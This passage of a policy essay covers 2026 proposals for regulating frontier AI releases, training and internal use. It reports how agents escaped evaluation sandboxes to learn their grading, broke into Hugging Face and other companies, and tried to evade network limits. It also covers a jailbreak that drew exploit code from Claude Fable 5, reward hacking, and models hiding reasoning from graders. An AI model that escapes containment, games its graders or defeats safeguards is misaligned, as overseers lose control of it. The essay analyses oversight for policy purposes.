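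A certificate for a frontier model would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than one for an airliner. Requiring one could still block the release of a model that fails the existing tests.

### Anthropic's proposal

In June 2026, Anthropic put forward the most detailed plan by a leading developer for a power to block releases. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's chief executive, Amodei, argued that governments should regulate frontier AI much as the FAA regulates aircraft, and should be able to block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards.

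Amodei had earlier opposed going this far. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might become dangerous but not what form the danger would take. Rules written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their tests and safety procedures, so that lawmakers could use the evidence later. He thinks the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview showed that binding rules were now needed.

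Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would apply to a developer that meets two conditions:

- It builds models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train. FLOP are floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic in training. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips would take about 12 days to perform that many.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

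The second condition exempts small companies and universities, even a small company that trains a dangerous model. Anthropic accepts that the computing power needed to train such a model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on a model's abilities may eventually make more sense.

The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Developers would test for each, publish a risk report at least every six months, and publish a system card whenever they released a materially more capable model or weakened its safeguards. They would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the government.

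Each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company within six months after the law passes. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted risk report and the developer's most capable models, and would publish a review stating any disagreement with the report's main conclusions. The developer could protect confidential information but could not otherwise control what the evaluator published. Because companies might look for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

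Anthropic is less definite about the power to block a release, and offers lawmakers several options. In one, a government agency could act if a developer had not published the required documents, or if the evaluator was not independent, was not qualified, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

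Anthropic's option differs from aviation regulation more than Amodei's comparison suggests. An airliner stays on the ground until the FAA approves it. Under Anthropic's option, a developer could release a model without waiting for approval, and the agency would step in only after finding a violation. The evaluator must review the latest risk report, which may be months older than the newest model. The threat of losing the next launch would still give a developer a strong reason to cooperate, but it might not stop the first dangerous release.

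OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, does not go as far. Its evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute adds that most of what OpenAI's scheme needs to work does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. Anthropic likewise says that the central part of its own plan does not exist yet, since there is no mature industry of independent evaluators.

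### What existing rules require before a release

The US government already tests frontier models before release, but only with the developers' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, runs the tests. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, then with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers also give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards, and the newer agreements allow tests in classified settings.

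President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a second route. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The government and the developer then choose those partners together. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of cyber ability. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release.

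The 30 days are a compromise. The draft that Trump declined to sign in May allowed up to 90, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The White House completed the framework by early August but did not publish it. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, citing sources who described the framework, reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, officials log who uses it, and the developer's employees have limited access. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they would release. That reduces the risk that the tested model differs from the released one, but leaves less time to change the model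 if the test finds problems.

The framework leaves out open models, which need an outside check before release more than any others because nobody can recall them afterwards. It also barely covers biology or loss of control, since the order's classified test measures cyber ability.

European law is stricter. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to test the model and reduce that risk. Developers who sign the Code of Practice send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model around the time they put it on the market, and often need an independent evaluation. They do not have to wait for approval, but since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to investigate a model and require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

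American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and large developers must summarize their assessment of catastrophic risk in that report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Amodei groups Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, with these two as transparency legislation. In December 2025, however, Trump signed an order to discourage state AI laws that conflict with his lighter approach, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explained.

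The newest American arrangement is the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it, and that it calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

| Rule | Who acts | What they do, and when | Can anyone stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
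| US executive order, June 2026 | Developers of covered closed models, if they choose | Give the government access up to 30 days before trusted partners | No |
| CAISI agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Share models for testing before release | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of the largest general-purpose models sold in the EU | Assess risks and report around the time of release | No approval needed, but the Commission can require a restriction or recall |
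| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Publish a report by the time of release | No, but the state can seek fines |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish safety plans and report incidents, from January 2027 | No approval needed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Disclose safety information | Amodei treats it as a transparency law |
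| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies that signed | Set up internal controls and hire an outside auditor | No |

None of these rules requires a developer to wait for permission before releasing a model. Yet in June 2026 the US government took a frontier model off the market within three days of its release, using a power not listed in the table.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

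On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. On 12 June, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to both models, which required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

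The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The safeguards were supposed to restrict this kind of help.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks examining the report with the government and Amazon. It found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models, could produce the same demonstration exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the method had not exposed any of the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusually dangerous.

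As a safety margin, Anthropic had set its classifiers to also block some requests that were probably harmless. It says the Amazon method got into this margin and gave access only to routine defensive work. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this output added little danger, though the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It does not show that the government was wrong to worry on 12 June. Officials had a report that some safeguards had failed on a model Anthropic considered dangerous without them, and they could not yet know what else the method could do. A short suspension while experts checked would have been easier to defend than one that lasted until the end of the month.

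Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards that were in place when the government stopped the release.

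On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers got the model back the next day, 19 days after losing it.

The case shows that a government can act quickly against a hosted model, but also that without a suitable law it may use one that fits the problem poorly. Export controls restrict access to a technology by nationality, but an American criminal could have misused Fable 5 as easily as a foreign one. The order became a general ban only because Anthropic couldn't tell its American and foreign customers apart.

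Lawyers have also questioned whether export law fits. An essay in the Harvard Law Review considered whether the Department of Commerce could instead have listed the models themselves as controlled items. The essay concluded that this was unlikely, because in May 2025 the Trump administration had withdrawn the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

Afterwards, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score very low on added ability. If the government and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have argued about the score rather than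 whether there was a problem.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power for joint research.

### How the government has used its early access

Two weeks after the Fable 5 order, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, opened a preview to a small group on 26 June, and told the government who was in the group.

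OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

In *Scoop* (8 July 2026), an unnamed source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". The official had a legal point, since the order creates no licence and, according to Just Security, the president could not have created one without a law to support it.

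Companies may still feel unable to refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, had already described the arrangement as involuntary approval that was only called voluntary. This reading fits the timing and OpenAI's acceptance of a request it openly disliked. But no published evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI, which also had its own reasons to want good relations with the government.

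GPT-5.6 came out before the framework was ready, so it was not a normal use of the 30-day window. The clearest example of normal use so far is GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the government's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process" in an interview the day before its release. It is unclear how long the review took. The White House was showing companies its newly completed framework on 4 August, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, so a review under the finished framework could have lasted about 30 days at most.

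Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reported that Google planned to release the model more widely only after testing with US agencies and a small group of partners, and that it had given no date. Within a few months, pre-release government testing has therefore become normal for the most capable American models, even though no law requires it.

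### Delay and the "DMV for AI"

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, has dismissed this kind of regulation as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait in line for driving licences. The worry is that an agency that can't lose customers to a competitor will be slow, and that nobody will hold it responsible for the benefits people miss while they wait.

Delaying a release has drawbacks. OpenAI complained that the restrictions on GPT-5.6 kept its best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on release could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. Amodei himself says the typical drug takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wants faster approval for medicines that AI helps discover. An AI agency could easily become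 just as slow.

The delays so far have been much shorter. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days late, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Those are small losses if the tests prevent a serious attack, and defenders could have used some of that time if they had had the model first. But the June order's 30 days come before trusted partners get access, so most defenders wait along with everyone else while the government tests the model. The government could partly fix this by giving some defenders access during its review.

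A legal deadline would also help. If the agency had not objected within a fixed time, the developer could release the model. But an understaffed agency might let models through unexamined while the public assumed that someone had checked them. The deadline would work only if the agency also had the money and expertise to review models in time.

### Which companies benefit

Strict rules may also protect the companies that already lead. A large developer can keep experts in Washington to answer questions, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6, but a smaller one may not be able to spare them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Anthropic's proposal would bring new accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance.

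Anthropic's size threshold answers part of this objection, because companies below it would have no new duties. Anthropic still has an interest of its own, but the rules would apply first to it and its largest rivals, and a proposal can be sound even if the people making it would profit.

The unpublished federal framework gives the largest companies a different advantage, because they have seen the rules and can plan for them. Smaller laboratories do not know which models it covers, what the thresholds are, or who counts as a trusted partner, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A company that is growing towards the frontier cannot prepare for a review whose terms it isn't allowed to read. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Publishing everything except the classified tests would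 remove much of this advantage.

### Political misuse

A government that can block a model can use that power against a company it dislikes. This is a serious concern in the United States because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge called the move "Orwellian", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job as director of CAISI after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to the company.

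In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could let it punish companies that oppose the administration. The left-leaning Center for American Progress gives the example of a president who secretly grants his own party early access to a model before an election and denies it to the other party. He might also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which his family has invested go ahead.

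These critics disagree about the remedy. The James Madison Institute thinks any regulatory choke point will eventually become a political tool. It would prefer that laboratories voluntarily share significantly more capable models with CAISI a few weeks before release. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and says the action against Mythos might have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power with mandatory disclosure and court review.

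Anthropic's framework includes similar protections. The agency might have to go to court for each remedy, with a faster procedure in an emergency. It could act only on the listed violations, not on its own opinion of the risk, and it would have to treat equally capable models alike. Under these limits, the government could hardly have suspended Fable 5 on the basis of the Amazon report alone. It would have needed a finding of significant risk from the company or an independent evaluator. This requirement would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it could also slow the response to an emergency that nobody had yet evaluated.

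American courts might treat publishing a model as a form of speech. A licensing law would then need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to appeal, and the government would have to justify each refusal.

The voluntary system has none of these safeguards. When the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, OpenAI agreed, so there was no formal decision for a court to review and no published standard to compare the request with. Fear of political misuse is therefore a better argument for writing the power to block a release into law, with limits, than for leaving it to private requests.

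### Approval that reassures without informing

Government testing can also give people more confidence than the tests justify. Many people will assume a model is safe if they hear that officials have reviewed it. But CAISI's reviews concentrate on national security, and the classified test in the June order covers only cyber ability. A model could do well on both and still give harmful advice to a vulnerable teenager or act outside its instructions at work. When Altman described the Astra review as productive, customers learned nothing about what the testers had found.

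Secrecy makes this worse. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, pointed out that because the threshold is classified, the government could widen or narrow its reviews without telling anyone. Some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed report on how a model attacks software would help attackers. But officials could name the version they tested, the kinds of harm they looked for and how long they had to test, while withholding the dangerous details.

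Anthropic's proposal would require independent evaluators to publish whether the developer's evidence was adequate and whether they agreed with its conclusions, so that readers could tell an endorsement from a limited check. Anthropic also argues that following the federal rules should not protect a developer from liability under state law. A company could then be sued for harm caused by a model that had passed every required test, which would give it a reason to look for dangers those tests did not cover.

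## The case for reviewing models before training and internal use

An agency whose powers begin at release can't protect anyone from harm a model causes before then. A model may spend months on the developer's computers before customers get it, while engineers train it further, testers probe its dangerous abilities and employees use it for ordinary work. Some researchers, and recently some developers, therefore want a review before training starts and another before staff begin using the model.

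### Why release may be too late

Regulators test cars, toys and medicines before sale because these products mainly endanger the people who use them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argued that powerful AI models are different because they can harm the public without leaving the company that develops them. METR compared them with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which researchers have to secure long before anyone uses them.

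A thief could copy the model's weights and use them without the developer's filters or account checks. Employees could misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons, without outsiders knowing. The model could also pursue goals its developers never intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to other computers. METR warned that this could happen even during training.

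Training is also harder to undo than release. A company can take a model off the market or stop its staff from using it, which ends the risk from those uses, but someone could still steal the weights for as long as they exist. This is the main reason to review models before training as well as before internal use.

METR still considered tests before release necessary. It wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use at the latest, secure their weights before training anything more powerful, and publish how they decide to train larger models. Three months earlier, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had similarly argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and it counted training and fine-tuning as development.

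METR also objected to companies that develop models in secret and announce them only at release. A strict review before release could prolong that secrecy. If a company may not sell a model but may use it freely, it can use the model on its own code and research during the review. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept models that they withheld from customers. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, and the public heard about the model only in April. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September but hoped to train later models from the same base model, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

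A review before training is limited because there is no model to test yet. Reviewers have to forecast the model's abilities from smaller or earlier ones, and they may be badly wrong. OpenAI misjudged even a model it had already trained, as its chief scientist admitted after the July break-in at Hugging Face. Reviewers at this stage can therefore learn more about the company than about the model. They can ask whether the weights will be safe from thieves, whether the model could get out of its training environment, who will monitor the run and who can stop it. Testers can then check the forecast against checkpoints as training proceeds.

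### What went wrong inside the companies in 2026

The first case was the OpenAI model for long tasks, which failed while staff were using it, and the company then paused their access. A release review could not have prevented these failures, because they happened before any release. Even a review before internal use would have missed them if it had relied on the tests OpenAI had at the time.

In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* says they did this to find out how the evaluation was grading them. A release review could not have prevented the break-in. Such reviews normally include cybersecurity evaluations, so a more thorough one would have meant more tests of this kind and more chances for an escape. The useful check would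 have been an inspection of the test environment before the agents started.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitoring system. In that test, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it already understood, so the result may overstate how well the system works. But even a much slower alert would have left time to stop the agents.

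Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* notes that Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that Claude had escaped from testing and breached three companies. The harm again came from the tests, so checking the test environment might have helped the companies, but holding back the product would not have.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly and tightened its network restrictions in August. In September a model in training got past the restrictions and reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is the clearest case for a review before training, since the model was still in training and not about to be released. It also shows the limits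 of such a review, because reviewers who had approved the network restrictions would have been wrong. OpenAI caught the problem because it had monitoring as a second layer of protection.

In all four cases, models behaved in ways their developers had not intended. None involved stolen weights or misuse by staff, so they support METR's warning about unintended goals much better than its other two warnings. The closest incident to a theft came in April, when an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches. Access to a model on someone else's server is much less dangerous than a copy of the weights, because the server's owner can revoke it.

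Many cybersecurity specialists blame the incidents on poor security and see no new kind of danger in them. AI as Normal Technology partly agrees. It argues that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that companies will need better ones as agents become more capable. It supports making companies liable for what their agents do and setting standards for how they organise safety work. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but it applies only after someone has been harmed. If OpenAI could have prevented the break-in with methods it already knew about, that is a good reason to have someone check that those methods are in place before a run begins.

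### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a company should have to write structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI calls that a "north star" because new abilities emerge at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

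The documentation should cover what training teaches the model. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever earns a high score, so a model that gets its score by cheating learns to cheat. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several precautions:

- AI agents and people both check the training data, and graders penalise models that exploit the test environment.
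- The company tracks how often the model recognises a test, and sets limits beyond which this blocks further progress.
- Automated graders do not see the model's chain of thought. A model that gets marks for its reasoning may learn to hide the parts that would cost it marks.

The company must also be able to contain the model and notice an escape. OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack its own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train. It also recommends keeping records of the agents' actions that nobody can edit. A live monitoring system would alert someone on call, and the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

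Several senior managers would review the safety case, including the research lead or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each could veto the run, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report. This is stricter than OpenAI's procedure for releases, in which leadership can overrule its safety advisers. The managers in charge of a run would also be accountable for its safety case and for any incident, and both would count in their performance reviews.

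OpenAI also wants to trace everything a model has been used for, such as writing training data or grading other models. If the model turns out to be misaligned, engineers could then find and remove its influence on later models. A release review that looked only at the newest model could easily miss a fault picked up from an earlier one.

The guidelines leave gaps before and after reinforcement learning, the only stage they cover. Pretraining comes first, so a base model that could be stolen already exists by the time the guidelines apply. They also don't cover internal or external deployment, although OpenAI requires separate safety reviews before both. In November, OpenAI added that it now thinks frontier training should have no live internet access. It relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring at this stage because it can't yet trust alignment to prevent harm.

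thezvi thought the full list would be "miles ahead of where we are today", though still not a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted more people to have a veto, including the board and ordinary technical staff. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. Otherwise, a company with good sandboxes could record few incidents while its models became steadily more inclined to break out.

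American agencies have published similar advice. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices, described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They include starting or resuming a training run, evaluation or deployment only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, and having outside auditors assess the controls. The framework OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European law covers its released models, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

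### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted the time to protect the weights better and improve the models' alignment, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the work wasn't good enough by January. Small-scale research inside the company continues.

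Anthropic put security before training, the order METR recommended in 2025. It had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had also begun to require tightly restricted computers for its most sensitive models. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers got better at detecting misuse.

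After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, its researchers must wait 14 days before using it to develop more capable successors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

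Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up this work. METR spent August to October inside Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought Anthropic's own use of AI probably explained around 80% of the speed-up. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the estimate on trust.

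A waiting period limits how often a new model can start helping to build its successor. A 90-day wait would allow this at most four times a year, however fast the models worked, and a 60-day wait would allow it six times. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow it 26 times, so for now it hardly limits the pace. It mainly gives researchers two weeks to study a new model before that model starts to affect the next one.

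Safety, security and alignment work is exempt from the wait, as long as Anthropic has confirmed the model is safe to use internally. Researchers need to use a model to study it, and a strong model can help find weaknesses in the company's defences. Without the exemption, the wait would slow the work it is meant to allow time for.

Amodei wants Congress to turn these measures into law for every company at or near the frontier. He proposes five principles:

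- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model, starts using one internally or releases one. It also discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or a licensed outside tester examines the model. Officials can block training and internal use as well as release if the risk is unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts work inside the company, with access close to that of an employee.
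- **A speed limit.** A company waits roughly 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The regulator can extend the wait.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Officials can block the training or use of a model that reaches a set level of ability without matching safety and security.

These powers would go well beyond Anthropic's June framework, which concentrated on released models. They would also go beyond a draft bill that Politico reported in October Anthropic had been pitching in Congress. Under the draft, only the Department of Commerce could ask a judge to halt a model, and it would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Tech Trenches contrasts the two proposals and notes that the essay names no bill or sponsor for the speed limit. Anthropic may have changed its mind in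 six weeks, or it may have asked for what it thought Congress would pass. Until there is a new bill, nobody can tell which version the company will lobby for.

### Who could check

Outsiders never saw the original schedule for Anthropic's next model and will not see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to begin. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, Anthropic said it had put off a pretraining run "for more than a month". Tech Trenches accepts that the delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. The disclosure is decent evidence that Anthropic changed its plans, but it doesn't show what the company achieved with the extra time.

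The 14-day wait is even harder to check, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. The distinction is often unclear. For example, a method that stops a coding agent from faking its test results makes the agent both safer and a better programmer, and may go into the next model. The essay suggests that an evaluator could judge what counts. According to Tech Trenches, the essay doesn't say that anyone will record which jobs used the new model during the 14 days, or publish the record. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

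Embedded evaluators are the best reply to these objections. An evaluator with an employee's access could read the training schedule, look up which projects had used a model and ask the engineers about doubtful cases. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such access in September. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they have so far let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

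OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Their first assessments concentrate on training and internal use. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the evaluators can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible, depending on the assessment.

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. It will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell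 it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

thezvi welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. They are still a clear improvement on ten days with a finished model, because Apollo can compare what OpenAI says about its training with the records. But neither the agreements nor the training guidelines give an evaluator a veto, so OpenAI could go ahead with a run that Apollo thought unsafe.

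A company that waits alone also can't make its rivals wait. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, Constantin reports. Amodei proposes a law that would bind all the leading American companies. He thinks these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He argues that this lead leaves time for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to slow Chinese developers.

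Two 90-day waits add up to about half of a one-year lead. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models and test the new one in the meantime. But the loss would grow with each generation of models, and if the lead is closer to six months, the United States has little room for long waits. Amodei rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

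The companies may also agree on some rules without waiting for Congress. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, thezvi reports. The body could at least give them common definitions of "new frontier model" and "safety work", which they would need for a waiting period.

### Limits on how capable AI may become

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a different kind of limit, on how much more intelligent AI systems become than people. They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. The limit could rise as confidence in safety grew and as people became more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

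The proposed limit goes further than a safety review. Under OpenAI's training guidelines, a company can continue a run once it has shown that the run is safe enough, but the limit might require it to stop even with a good safety case. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. It doesn't yet include a number, a date or anyone to enforce it.

OpenAI's suggested starting point is perplexity, which engineers calculate from a model's word-by-word predictions. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of p₁, the one after that p₂, and so on for n words, then

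perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gives the correct word a 1 in 10 chance has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to 1 in 5, its perplexity falls to 5. Pretraining makes a model better at this prediction, so engineers can track perplexity during the run. A regulator could therefore stop a run partway through based on its perplexity, whereas a test of hacking ability needs a model that can already carry out tasks.

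Perplexity would be a poor limit on its own. The number depends on which text the testers choose and how the model splits it into tokens, so companies would have to agree on a common test. Post-training can also make a model far better at tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and has decided to publish its own models' figures over time despite their commercial sensitivity.

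## How competition and revenue affect the review

A developer can't sell a model until its safety review ends, whoever conducts it, while rivals keep releasing theirs. This gives the developer a reason to cut tests, rush them or accept weaker evidence. People who worked on several launches say this has happened. Public documents confirm some of their claims but rarely include full dates.

### How long reviews have taken

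OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and said in its announcement that it had spent six months making the model safer. The six months included further training as well as tests.

The review of GPT-4o was much more hurried. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed employees, that OpenAI had squeezed its new tests for catastrophic risks into one week. One of them said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. An unnamed company representative agreed the schedule had been too tight, but said a week had been enough to finish the tests. OpenAI denied cutting corners and acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

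The planned party shows that managers expected the model to pass, and anyone who found a serious problem that week would have had to persuade them to cancel the launch. It does not prove that OpenAI would have launched the model whatever the tests found. The review also extended beyond that week, since outside experts had tested earlier checkpoints. OpenAI published the system card in August, nearly three months after the launch. It gave persuasion, the riskiest category, a borderline Medium rating, which the company's rules at the time allowed. Despite the hurried tests, OpenAI therefore doesn't seem to have released a model that broke those rules, although outsiders had to wait until August to find out.

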